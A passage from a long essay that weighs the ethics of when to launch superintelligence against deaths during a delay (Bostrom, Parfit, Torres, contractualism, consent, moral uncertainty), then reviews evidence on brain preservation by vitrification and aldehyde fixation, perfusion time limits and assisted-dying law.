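### What people care about besides years

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the models leave out most of what people want. Ordinary people, he argued, want their children to have happy lives, don't want the world to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. He thought the paper, which compares developing AI to surgery, treated the patient's wishes as irrelevant and left a planner to decide when to operate.

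Bostrom replied that he was studying one part of a complicated moral question and would not defend the result as his whole view. He repeated that people's care for their children might be balanced by care for their parents. Wanting the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis that he had put off. AI could help people understand the world better, he said, and most already live among devices and institutions they don't understand. He also said that working out the costs and benefits could help a patient to decide without taking the decision away from him. (Whether anyone may take such a risk for people who haven't agreed to it is a further question.)

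The reply about understanding is the weakest, since a good explanation may not comfort someone who fears living in an alien world. The analysis Bostrom put off matters most, because even a modest concern for the future greatly changes the answer. A commenter recalculated the timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the case with a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and would still expect to live about 1,008 years. People willing to give up half would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table.

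The sacrifice is much smaller if the death rate is closer to the real one. At a death rate of 1%, people who waited 11 years to launch would have a life expectancy of about 1,186 years. That is only three years less than if they launched on the date best for them, and 66 years more than if they launched at once.

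## Whether people alive today may risk the existence of future generations to save themselves

Parfit opens his paper on future people by imagining that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but only in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. Parfit asks whether this would be bad, and whether the people who chose it would have acted wrongly.

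On the narrowest person-affecting views, the answer to both questions is no, because everyone alive gains centuries and people who are never born can't lose anything. Parfit thinks this is deeply mistaken. He argues that, given what humanity could achieve in the next million or billion years, the long lives would benefit the people who had them far less than humanity's survival would benefit those who came later. On the total view the difference is enormous. Eight billion people living for a thousand years would have 8 trillion years of life. If humanity stayed on Earth for another billion years with a population of 10 billion, it would have more than a million times as much.

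Parfit adds that it would be similarly wrong to increase existential risks or to ignore them. That conclusion needs some further argument, because launching a superintelligence to save lives differs from his case in two ways. The launch might kill people who never agreed to it, and it might also succeed, in which case humanity would go on.

### Having no children, letting humanity end, and gambling

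If every couple freely chose not to have children, humanity would disappear without anyone dying early or being coerced. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sees nothing bad in this outcome. Torres quotes the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who saw nothing wrong with celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

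Torres explains the disagreement by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering and early death. Torres thinks nothing else about extinction is bad, so a painless and voluntary extinction would not be bad. Sidgwick and Parfit think it is also bad to lose what would have come afterwards.

Letting humanity end is slightly different from causing it to end. Suppose a virus is making everyone infertile, and people could find a cure but prefer to spend the money on themselves. Nobody dies any sooner, though many people who wanted children never have them. Torres could object on behalf of those people, but not on behalf of the children they would have had.

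A launch that might kill everyone differs from neglecting a cure for infertility in two ways. The deaths would be terrible in themselves, so even someone who agrees with Torres about childlessness has a strong reason to fear the launch. But people would also launch in order to save lives, which is no one's reason for neglecting a cure for infertility. The ethics of the launch therefore depends both on how much the loss of future generations counts and on what people may do to each other for the sake of a cure.

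### Complaints from people who never exist

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that the loss of future generations doesn't make extinction wrong. She relies on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person can reasonably reject a principle only because of what it would do to somebody.
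2. Someone who never exists has no interests for a principle to damage.
3. So nobody can reject a principle that allows extinction on the ground that it would keep people from being born.

She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She thinks only the harms to existing people count.

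Parfit accepts that failing to create someone leaves nobody with a complaint. But people who do come to exist and live well have reason to be grateful, and he thinks morality includes giving people such reasons as well as avoiding complaints. He notes that Scanlon doesn't claim that contractualism covers all of morality. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) go further, arguing that nothing in contractualism rules out a claim to be brought into existence, and that Finneron-Burns simply assumes possible people can't have one. Parfit's view is easier to accept, since it is hard to see who would hold such a claim if the person never exists.

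Even if Finneron-Burns is right, her argument doesn't show that the gamble is permissible. A failed launch would kill about eight billion existing people, each of whom would have a complaint against it. The people who would die during a delay would have complaints too, and contractualists usually compare complaints one person at a time instead of adding them up.

That method can favour launching AI even when it is very likely to kill everyone. Suppose a launch now has a 20% risk of killing everyone, and waiting a year would lower the risk to 18%. Waiting would deprive a patient with a month to live of an 80% chance of 1,400 more years, or 1,120 years on average. It would give a healthy young person two percentage points of safety, worth about 28 years. The patient's complaint is 40 times as strong, so it takes priority however many young people there are. Somebody is always a month from death,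 so if each year's wait cuts the risk by a tenth, the method would favour an immediate launch at any risk below about 91%.

Few people would accept that. A contractualist can avoid it by considering what actually happens to people instead of their chances. If the launch fails, every young person who dies has a complaint as strong as the patient's. But the contractualist must then say how much an unlikely disaster counts, and contractualism has no obvious figure for this.

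### Humanity as something worth keeping

Other philosophers think extinction would be bad even if unborn people have no complaint. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, which he calls its final value. Fanciullo explains that Frick compares humanity to wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures. Someone who properly values such a thing wants it to survive.

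This explains why people might mourn the end of humanity without thinking they should have as many children as possible. Similarly, someone who loves elephants wants them to exist in a thousand years, but doesn't need there to be as many as possible.

It is harder to say how much risk Frick's reason would allow to save lives. In a burning museum, most people would save a child before a painting, however great. Humanity is worth far more than a painting, but if the chance of losing it were one in a million and a year's delay meant tens of millions of deaths, its final value might not be enough to justify waiting. At a risk of 20%, it very plausibly would be. Unlike the total view, Frick's comparison doesn't measure the value of humanity in lives, so it gives no way to locate the line between these two cases.

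Samuel Scheffler argues from the interests of people already alive. He asks each reader to imagine living a normal lifespan, knowing that a disaster will kill everyone else 30 days after the reader's death. He expects that many activities would then seem pointless, such as starting a long search for a cancer cure that nobody would be left to benefit from. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that humanity's disappearance threatens our ability to value other things far more than our own deaths do, and that in this specific sense humanity's survival matters more to us than our own.

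Scheffler's argument counts heavily against Parfit's thousand-year lives, because people would spend centuries knowing that nobody would come after them and might find the extra time rather empty. It bears less directly on the gamble of launching AI. A launch that killed everyone at once would leave nobody to live in a world without successors, and a successful one could allow both successors and long lives. But the argument does challenge any calculation that measures people's interests only in years. If people care more about humanity's survival than about their own, a launch that lengthens their lives on average could still be bad for them by their own standards. Whether people really feel this way is an empirical question that philosophers can't settle by imagining how they would react.

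Economists have a simple way to show how much caring about successors matters. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, let *m* be a person's yearly chance of dying while humanity survives, and *M* the yearly chance of extinction. A purely selfish person then weights well-being *t* years from now by

(1 − m)ᵗ × (1 − M)ᵗ

Someone who cares equally about every member of a family line of constant size weights well-being *t* years from now by (1 − *M*)ᵗ alone, because births replace deaths. If *m* is 1% and *M* is 0.1%, the selfish person counts well-being in 50 years at about 58% of its present value, and the person who cares about the family counts it at about 95%.

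Someone who cares only about the survival of their family line has no reason to risk extinction to prevent individual deaths during a delay. Most people presumably fall somewhere between this view and caring only about their own lives. Growiec and Prettner find that people who think extinction is more likely should become more impatient, and so have less incentive to invest in preventing it.

Kaczmarek and Beard have also argued, in a later paper, that ending humanity would wrong the dead. Earlier generations gave up comfort, and sometimes their lives, for posterity, and those sacrifices would be less worthwhile if humanity ended. On this view, even a unanimous decision to stop having children would wrong those earlier generations. The argument gives some support to taking the gamble, but more to refusing it. Someone who left her savings to cancer research in 1950 would presumably want the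 cures to arrive soon, but not at a serious risk of there being no patients. Debts to the dead are seldom strong enough to require living people to die for them, so the argument adds to the case against the gamble without deciding it.

### The living people who would bear the risk

In Parfit's case everyone chooses the long life, so the only possible victims are people who never exist, whereas many of the gamble's possible victims are alive and have not chosen anything.

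Young people would bear most of the extra risk of an early launch, because they are the most likely to live through a delay and reach a safer one. If the risk is 8% and still falling by a tenth each year, launching immediately is in the interest of an 80-year-old but not of a 27-year-old, even though both may gain the same centuries of life.

Children have even less to gain from speed, and they can't consent to the risk. Parents may consent to dangerous surgery for a sick child, but not for a healthy child in order to cure her grandfather. The comparison is imperfect because the launch could also give the child a far longer life. But if people waited, she would almost certainly still be alive to benefit, and the launch would be more likely to go well.

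Some adults would also refuse. They may not want to live for centuries, or may think nobody should take such a risk with humanity.

People do impose risks on each other for good reasons. An ambulance that runs a red light endangers pedestrians to save a stranger, and hardly anyone objects. But the danger to each pedestrian is tiny, and any of them may one day be the patient. An AI launch with a risk of several percent is much more dangerous. It also happens only once, so today's young people would bear the risk without being able to benefit in old age from others taking the same risk.

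### Asking for consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström says that, unlike the driver, the head of OpenAI has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking when he decides whether to release a new model.

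The taxi example illustrates well the need to ask people before putting them at risk, but it makes the benefit look trivial. If one of the relatives were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, jumping it might be reasonable, though the driver would still have to ask the others.

Häggström doesn't think that everyone should have to agree. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse, but he notes that technological progress would stop if each person could veto large engineering projects. If they can't, some people face the effects of these projects without having consented. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom this year, he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom's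 paper compares the launch to surgery but does not mention consent.

The complaint is fair. A surgeon who has worked out that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's permission, and developing AI would put everyone at risk, not just one patient.

Supporters of speed can reasonably reply that people are already dying of ageing without their consent. If a majority rejects an AI launch that would have saved these people, they die because of a decision they may have opposed.

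One reply is that ageing, not the voters, kills these people. As with Ruth's missed cure, this reply is more convincing when a company chooses to wait than when a government forbids the work. But a government may stop a surgeon whose equipment could blow up the hospital, even if the patient on the table will die. Whether stopping the surgeon is justified depends on how likely the explosion is and whether the government lets the surgeon operate once the equipment is safe.

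Majority consent also doesn't fully answer the objections of people who refuse. Voters routinely impose small risks on each other through decisions about roads and power stations, but 60% of the world probably could not rightly accept a one-in-five chance of killing the other 40%, even for a great benefit. For a vote to justify the gamble, the risk probably has to be low enough that those who lose could not reasonably call it an attack on their lives.

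How low the risk must be is a matter of judgement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasoned that humanity faces other dangers anyway and AI might save people from them. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks add up. At 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

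A vote to pause AI can also be reversed at the next election, while extinction is permanent, so a pause seems the safer choice. But reversing the vote does not help people who have already died during the pause. Voters therefore have a reason to approve pauses for limited periods and to ask each time whether another year is likely to improve safety enough to justify the delay.

Consent from everyone alive would answer the complaints of living people, but it would leave Parfit's question open, because the people in his thousand-year example all agree to their choice and he still thinks they act wrongly.

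### When nobody is sure which view is right

A person may find the total view implausible without being certain that it is false. One way to handle such doubts is to treat them like doubts about facts. The person gives each moral view a probability, works out how good each option is according to that view, and averages the results, weighted by the probabilities.

The table uses numbers from the earlier timing model to show how this changes the gamble. It assumes a 20% risk today that falls by a tenth each year, a 1% annual death rate until launch, and 1,400 more years of life after a success.

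| Years until launch | Risk of killing everyone | Life expectancy of people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1,120 years |
| 8.6 | 8.1% | 1,189 years |
| 11 | 6.3% | 1,186 years |
| 15 | 4.1% | 1,169 years |
| 20 | 2.4% | 1,136 years |
| 30 | 0.8% | 1,054 years |

If only the living count, the best choice is to launch after 8.6 years. Waiting 30 years would mean that each person loses 135 years of life on average, or about 1.1 trillion years across eight billion people, but it would lower the risk of extinction by 7.2 percentage points. If humanity could otherwise have 10 billion billion years of life on Earth, the total view values that reduction at about 670,000 times the years lost. Someone who gives the total view even a two-in-a-million chance of being right should therefore wait.

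Many people find it absurd that, when moral theories are averaged, one barely credible theory can overrule all the others by assigning larger numbers. Critics of longtermism say that any theory on which eight billion living people amount to a rounding error is not worth taking seriously. The averaging also assumes a common scale for theories that measure different things. A presentist and a total utilitarian disagree about whether future people's years of life matter at all, and there is no obvious way to convert one theory's units into the other's.

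Bostrom and Ord have suggested a different approach, called the moral parliament. Each moral view sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person deciding thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain over what to do. A view with a two-in-a-million chance of being true would get almost no seats, so it could not dictate the result. A view with a 20% chance would have real influence, but other delegates could outvote it.

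In this case the bargain looks surprisingly easy, because life expectancy hardly changes near the date that is best for people alive today. Suppose presentists hold most of the seats. If they agreed to wait 15 years instead of 8.6, people alive today would lose about 20 of their 1,189 expected years of life, less than 2%, and the risk of extinction would halve. The total utilitarians would concede nearly anything else to get that. But the presentists would strongly resist a wait of 30 years.

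These figures understate the loss from the longer waits, since people alive today will grow older and their death rate will rise above 1%. The loss would also fall mostly on old people, who might send their own delegates if the parliament represented interests as well as theories. And the bargain depends on safety improving steadily throughout the wait. Still, the modest compromise seems more reasonable than either extreme, because someone who thinks there is a fair chance that future generations matter has reason to accept a somewhat later launch without dismissing the deaths in the meantime.

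The parliament's decisions depend on its voting rules and on how one divides similar views into parties, and nobody has shown which rules are right. It is more useful for thinking through a compromise than for calculating a launch date.

### What people think about extinction

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war prevents all future generations from existing. Torres counts only the harm done in the process of going extinct, and so thinks the last 1% of deaths is no worse than any other 1%.

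Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) put a similar comparison to 2,507 people in three samples: the British public, the American public and British students. In their version, one catastrophe kills 80% of the world's population and the other kills everyone. Most participants thought that people should prevent extinction, but only about a quarter found it uniquely bad, meaning that they judged the step from 80% dead to everyone dead worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead. The others seem to have been thinking mainly of the immediate deaths, as Torres does.

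The answers varied greatly with the scenario. Just under half of participants found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and a similar share did when the victims were zebras. The share rose to roughly three quarters among participants told that the survivors would build an extremely good future.

That last result matters for the gamble because supporters of superintelligence promise an extremely good future. The better they make success sound, the more likely people are to think that extinction would be a unique loss. But participants did not have the option of longer lives for themselves, so the study doesn't show how they would weigh such a future against their own deaths.

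Häggström expects that ordinary people would find it ridiculous to risk an AI catastrophe for the prospect of a much longer life. He guesses, without survey data, that most would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Even if he is right about their first reaction, people who refuse such a bet at 40 might accept it at 85 or after a cancer diagnosis.

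Government policy is weak evidence either way. Governments plan for climate change decades ahead and for nuclear waste centuries ahead, which would make little sense if they cared only about people alive today. But they also spend much more on present voters than on either problem, and they leave large debts to later generations.

The survey results also complicate Häggström's demand for a vote. If adding a sentence about how good the future would be can triple the share of people who find extinction uniquely bad, the result of a referendum on superintelligence could depend on whether the ballot described the cures, the deaths or the generations to come.

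## What brain preservation can keep intact

The arguments so far assume that anyone who dies before the launch loses its benefits for good. Advocates of brain preservation hope to change that by stabilising a person's brain with cold, chemicals or both soon after legal death, so that a later technology might revive the person. Revival could mean repairing the original brain, or running a computer model built from a detailed scan of it (emulation). If it worked, people who died before the launch would still get its benefits, only later. Nobody has ever revived a preserved person, but researchers can examine how much of a brain survives preservation.

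### Memory without electrical activity

If long-term memories consisted of electrical signals, they would vanish when the brain went silent, and there would be nothing to preserve. Surgery gives good evidence that they don't. For some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity ceases for a time. The patients wake up with their memories. Song and Dever (2025), in *Brain Freeze*, also mention people who fell into cold water and had no heartbeat or brain activity for around 90 minutes. After resuscitation, they had lost only their memories of what happened just before. (Aurelia Song co-founded Nectome, a company that sells brain preservation, and much of the evidence in this field comes from her or her colleagues.)

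The last few minutes of experience may depend on continuing brain activity, while older memories can survive without it. Most neuroscientists think these memories are stored largely in the pattern of synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Learning strengthens some synapses, weakens others, and adds or removes a few. In one experiment, researchers taught rats to fear a signal, removed the fear by weakening the synapses that carried the signal, and brought it back by strengthening them again. Personality probably depends on the same network, since brain injuries can change personality permanently, but researchers know less about how.

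A wiring diagram alone may not be enough to predict how a brain would behave. One would also need to know how strong each connection is and what kind of cell it belongs to. An electron microscope gives some of this information, because large synapses tend to be strong, but it doesn't show the chemical state of individual proteins. Nobody has yet read a person's memory from a preserved brain, so the claim that structure is enough rests on indirect evidence, and experts differ widely on how likely it is to be true.

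### When the information is gone

Doctors declare death when the heart and breathing, or the whole brain, have stopped for good. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a stricter criterion, information-theoretic death, by which a person is dead only when the structures that hold their memory and personality are so damaged that no technology could recover them, even in principle. Someone whose heart stopped ten minutes ago may be legally dead but not dead by Merkle's criterion, because their synapses are still in place. Cremation destroys those structures, so a cremated person is dead by both criteria.

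Nobody can test for information-theoretic death, because nobody knows what future technology could recover from damaged tissue. In 2010, the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth proposed a more practical test. He considers a brain well preserved if it is traceable, meaning that someone looking at three-dimensional images of it can follow each synapse back to the neurons it connects.

A brain that passes the traceability test has very probably kept its wiring, but one that fails may still contain clues that would let a better technology reconstruct the wiring. Many supporters of conventional cryonics, which uses antifreeze chemicals and deep cold, make this point and argue that information is very hard to destroy. They have a fair point about what is possible, but someone choosing between methods needs evidence that a method works, and traceability is the best evidence available so far.

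### Freezing and vitrification

Cryonics began with ordinary freezing. By 1949, biologists could freeze sperm cells and thaw them alive, and in 1964 Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, argued that people could be frozen in the same way until medicine could repair them. A California society froze the first person, James Bedford, in 1967. Tissue proved much harder to preserve than single cells. Song and Dever explain that a thawed kidney fails even when most of its cells survive, because ice crushes and tears the connections between them.

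Vitrification cools tissue without forming ice. A technician connects the body to a pump, washes out the blood and replaces much of the water in the tissue with cryoprotectants, which work like antifreeze. At a high enough concentration, the liquid hardens into a glass as it cools instead of crystallising. Song and Dever use the rule of thumb that chemical reactions slow by half for every 10 °C of cooling, which means a second's worth of decay would take 48 days in liquid nitrogen.

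The main problem is that the brain shrinks, because the blood-brain barrier, the tight lining of the brain's blood vessels, lets water out faster than it lets cryoprotectants in. *Honey I shrunk the brain*, a post on LessWrong, explains that a widely used solution called M22 has about 100 times the osmotic concentration of blood plasma, and that a brain perfused with it can lose half its weight or more. Cryonics Archive's *Micrographs of Vitrified Brain* shows a rabbit's cortex that was cooled to −130 °C and rewarmed. The tissue has no visible ice damage, but it is clearly dehydrated. A viewer can find synapses in such tissue but cannot follow the thin branches that lead to them.

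In a 2026 preprint, Greg Fahy, who pioneered vitrification, and colleagues at the company 21st Century Medicine tried to reverse the shrinkage. They perfused rabbit brains with M22 for an hour, then vitrified and rewarmed them. When they fixed the tissue while it was still full of M22, it was too compressed to trace. According to the abstract, the shrinkage was enough to "distort and obscure neuroanatomical detail". Diluting the M22 to an intermediate strength before fixing gave neurons with more normal shapes, but diluting it further made some neurons burst.

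According to *Honey I shrunk the brain*, the team reports a gentler way to wash out all the M22 without this damage but has not yet published the images. Without them, nobody can say whether the dehydrated tissue still has its wiring or whether the compression hides broken membranes.

### Brain tissue that works again

German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) showed in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* that vitrified brain tissue can function after rewarming. They took brain slices a third of a millimetre thick from adult mice that included the hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories. They soaked the slices in increasingly strong cryoprotectant, cooled them to −196 °C and stored them for between ten minutes and seven days.

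After rewarming, neurons in the vitrified slices fired and passed signals to each other, although those in one area had become harder to excite. The slices used about 24% less oxygen than fresh ones. Slices that received the same cryoprotectant without the deep cooling used 22% less, so the cryoprotectant caused nearly all of this loss.

German and colleagues also tested long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after intense stimulation, which many neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. At one set of synapses, responses grew by 58% in fresh slices and 38% in vitrified ones, but with only eight and seven slices respectively, that difference could be due to chance. At another set, responses grew by 25% in fresh slices and 48% in vitrified ones.

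This tests whether the tissue can still store something new, but not whether it kept what the mouse had already learned. The best evidence on that comes from roundworms, which are much simpler animals. Worms that had learned to recognise a smell still recognised it after scientists vitrified and revived them.

The team then tried whole mouse brains, pumping the cryoprotectant through the blood vessels. When they raised the concentration gradually, the brains shrank to about 45% of their normal weight and no synapse responded. Alternating strong cryoprotectant with a solution that put water back kept the brains at about 70%. The team stored these brains at −140 °C for up to eight days. About one attempt in three gave usable tissue, and synapses in slices of it also showed long-term potentiation. German and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect the best cases, since they left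 out the brains that showed no activity. They could observe the slices for only 10 to 15 hours before they deteriorated, as slices normally do.

The shrinkage matters for cryonics, where practitioners have treated a loss of half the brain's weight as a sign that cryoprotectant entered the tissue. German and colleagues' results suggest that this much dehydration can destroy function, at least with their solution and in mice. But the brain's structure may survive, and structure is what matters if revival depends on emulation.

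A human brain is also about 3,000 times heavier than a mouse's. Cryoprotectants soak into a thin slice from every side but reach the inside of a whole brain only through its blood vessels, and a large organ can crack or form ice if it warms unevenly. In *We're closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*, German told BBC Science Focus that the study was "a proof of principle in neural cryobiology, not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis". Researchers have had similar success with human tissue only on a very small scale. In *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification*, lab-grown clumps of human brain cells, pea-sized or smaller, were about as active after vitrification as untreated clumps.

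### Fixing the brain first

Neuroscientists can reliably keep brain tissue looking as it did in life by pumping an aldehyde, such as formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde, through its blood vessels. Within minutes, the aldehyde links neighbouring proteins together and holds everything in place. This process, called fixation, ends any ordinary prospect of the cells working again.

Song, then at 21st Century Medicine, combined aldehyde fixation with vitrification. In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which she and Fahy published in 2015 (under her former surname, McIntyre), the technician fixes the brain with aldehyde, then adds cryoprotectant over several hours. Because the aldehyde has stiffened the tissue, the cryoprotectant can enter slowly without the brain decaying or collapsing. The technician then cools the brain until it turns to glass.

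Hayworth's Brain Preservation Foundation had offered $100,000 in prizes for preserving a whole brain so that its neurons could be traced and it would likely last at least 100 years. Song's *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* describes how Hayworth judged her entries. He watched her preserve a rabbit brain and a pig brain over three days, sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers whenever he left them, and then cut and imaged them in his own laboratory. The images resolved details of 8 to 16 nanometres, much smaller than a synapse, which is about 100 nanometres wide. Nobody can image a whole pig brain this finely, so he sampled randomly chosen regions. He and another neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, traced neurons through the images and agreed that the method had won. The rabbit brain won the small-mammal prize in 2016, and the pig brain won the large-mammal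 prize in 2018.

The prize-winning result is still the strongest demonstration that the wiring of a large brain can be preserved. Hayworth chose the samples himself and released the data, which makes it more convincing than images a company selects. But the prize tested only structure. Reviving someone from a fixed brain would require either a scan detailed enough for emulation or a way to undo the chemical links created by fixation, molecule by molecule, and neither exists.

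Fixation's effect on the brain's molecules is less clear than its effect on the brain's shape. *Why do I believe preserving structure is enough*, a post making Nectome's case, cites an experiment that found no measurable difference in protein content between fixed and unfixed samples. This is good evidence that the proteins are still present, but the experiment measured tissue in bulk, so it can't show whether each synapse has kept every molecule in place and in the same chemical state.

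### Storing a fixed brain

Many brain banks keep fixed brains in fluid, at room temperature or in a refrigerator. This is cheap, and at room temperature it needs no machinery that could fail. According to *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, fluid storage preserves the visible structure for years or decades, but antibodies gradually stop binding to the proteins they are meant to detect. Scientists use those antibodies to locate particular molecules, so the loss could matter if emulation needs that information.

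Nectome now plans to fix the brain, add cryoprotectant and store the brain at about −32 °C, which is cold enough to slow chemistry but too warm to turn the solution to glass. The company expects brains stored this way to remain stable for thousands of years, according to the abstract of its 2026 preprint, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*.

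In a demonstration, Song preserved a rat's brain, then kept one half at −32 °C and left the other in an oven at 60 °C overnight. Andrew Critch, co-founder of a charitable fund that was considering supporting Nectome, watched the procedure, chose slices at random and had a university laboratory image them. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged both halves traceable and almost equally good.

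The oven test shows that fixed tissue is tough, but it is equivalent to only a short period of cold storage. As a rough rule, chemical reactions run half as fast for every 10 °C drop in temperature, though the amount varies by reaction. By that rule, twelve hours at 60 °C does about as much chemical damage as ten months at −32 °C, and a thousand years at −32 °C does about as much as 27 years at a room temperature of 20 °C. Fixed brains do keep their shape for 27 years at room temperature, so the claim about structure is plausible. The claim about molecules is weaker, because brains stored in fluid already show some molecular changes.

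### The first minutes after death

The prize-winning brains never went without oxygen, because the animals were under anaesthesia when fixation began. When people die in hospital or at home, their brains usually go without oxygen before anyone can preserve them. The table lists brains examined under an electron microscope, ordered by how long they went without blood flow before preservation began.

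| Brain | Time without blood flow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit and pig that won the prizes | None | Traceable |
| Rat in Nectome's demonstration | 5 minutes | Judged traceable |
| Pig in Nectome's preprint | 13.8 minutes | Well preserved |
| Two more pigs in the preprint | 18.3 and 22.8 minutes | Preservation failed |
| Man of 46 with ALS | About 90 minutes | Not traceable, and some regions received no fixative |
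| Man of 73 with cancer | 3 hours while cold, after two days short of oxygen | No obvious ice damage, but too shrunken to trace |
| Woman in her early 50s with ALS | 20 hours | Synapses visible, but tissue full of holes |

Preservation has to start quickly because the chemicals travel through the blood vessels and soon can't get through. *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026) lists the reasons: material blocks the vessels, the cells around them swell, the muscle-like cells in their walls contract, and eventually the walls break down. Areas that the fixative doesn't reach keep decaying, and without cryoprotectant they fill with ice when they freeze.

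Song put the limit at 12 minutes in rats after hundreds of experiments, provided the animal had received the blood thinner heparin before death. Nectome's preprint gives about 14 minutes for pigs, based on only the three pigs in the table. The results suggest the limit is between 13.8 and 18.3 minutes under those conditions, but three animals are too few to tell how much it varies.

Kalfus, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?*, reviewed 60 studies of how well fluid can be passed through the brain (perfusion) after its blood supply stops. Two of the four authors work for Nectome. Kalfus and colleagues found that perfusion gets worse quickly with time, but they found no sharp cut-off that held across studies. Some experiments achieved partial perfusion after 30 or even 60 minutes, often by cooling the animal or giving drugs that raise blood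 pressure. Brain banks have partly perfused some human brains hours or days after death.

These results leave room for improvement, and they don't by themselves show that a brain is well preserved, because fluid may reach most of a brain whose synapses have already decayed. A brain's connections can be traced only if nearly every small vessel stays open. Heparin helps most if the patient receives it before clots form. Drugs that dissolve existing clots can make damaged vessels bleed, according to the research roadmap *Biostasis*.

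The human cases are discouraging. The man of 46 had died with medical assistance and donated his body to research, and Song began perfusing it much sooner than cryonics teams usually manage. She calls his the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen, but she and Hayworth both think its connections can't be traced. The man of 73 had donated brain samples to Fahy's team, who stored them in liquid nitrogen for four years. When the team partly rehydrated some of them, a light microscope showed that the cells had regained their general shape. The team did not examine those samples with an electron microscope, which could have shown whether the connections were intact.

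*Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports the case of the woman with ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles, who died by assisted suicide in Germany. An independent doctor recorded an unnatural death, so the police and a prosecutor had to release the body before it could go to the hospital. The team removed her brain 20 hours after death and soaked it in fixative for two weeks. They examined one tiny core from the back of the brain and found synapses, but also many holes in the tissue between the cells. The condition of the rest of the brain is unknown. They have put it in vitrification solution and plan to keep it permanently at −150 °C.

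In 2025, *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* noted that nobody had yet shown that aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation keeps the connections across a whole human brain. The cases above don't change that. Pigs' hearts and blood vessels are similar enough to people's that the method could plausibly work in people if the team starts in time, but only a well-preserved human brain would confirm it.

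### Why most deaths come at the wrong time

To start perfusion within about 12 minutes of death, a team must be in the room and know almost exactly when the person will die. Nectome's first attempt on a pig in 2021 took 22 minutes from death to perfusion, and whole sections of the brain received no fixative. The surgery now takes four to seven minutes, but the team isn't there when someone dies suddenly. Ruth, the 80-year-old whose heart attack came two years before the cure, could not have been preserved this way unless she had already been planning her death for some other reason.

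In a slow death, failing lungs and circulation can starve the brain of oxygen in the last hours or weeks, while the heart is still beating. Song recalls a mentor who spent a week in a coma, during which one half of his brain received no blood. He had been promised a free preservation, but nobody told the cryonics organisation Alcor of his death until two hours later. Alcor took several days to collect his body, and by then could only freeze it without cryoprotectant.

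Dementia does much of its damage years before death. Alzheimer's disease destroys synapses and then neurons, and even perfect preservation would keep only what remains. Some memories that patients can no longer recall may still be stored, but nobody knows how many. A person who wanted to preserve an intact brain would have to do so early in the disease, when no US state would allow it. State assisted-dying laws require a prognosis of six months or less and the mental capacity to decide, and people with dementia have usually lost that capacity by the time they have six months to live.

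The best results would come from starting while the patient was alive and unconscious, as Song did with the prize animals. That would be illegal almost everywhere, because the procedure would kill the patient. Nectome therefore works within assisted-dying laws, which ten US states had passed by April 2025. The patient swallows the lethal drugs, and the team may begin only after the patient has been declared dead. According to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026), about ten minutes after the heart stops, the team inserts a tube, flushes out the blood and pumps in the aldehyde and then the cryoprotectant.

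This makes good preservation depend on an uncomfortable choice to die earlier. A patient who uses the law gives up days, weeks or months of certain life for the chance of revival. German, Grotemeyer and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that organ donors might hasten their deaths to help others. They suggest that doctors approve the assisted death before anyone assesses the patient as a donor. That separation is harder to maintain with brain preservation, because the patient may be choosing the date in order to be preserved.

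The law can also limit the options of people who have already decided to die. Germany's constitutional court upheld the right to assisted suicide in 2020, but doctors there may not give the lethal drug themselves. The woman with ALS had also asked to donate her organs, but the hospital could take only her corneas because German law had no established procedure for taking organs after her kind of death.

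### Providers, prices and numbers

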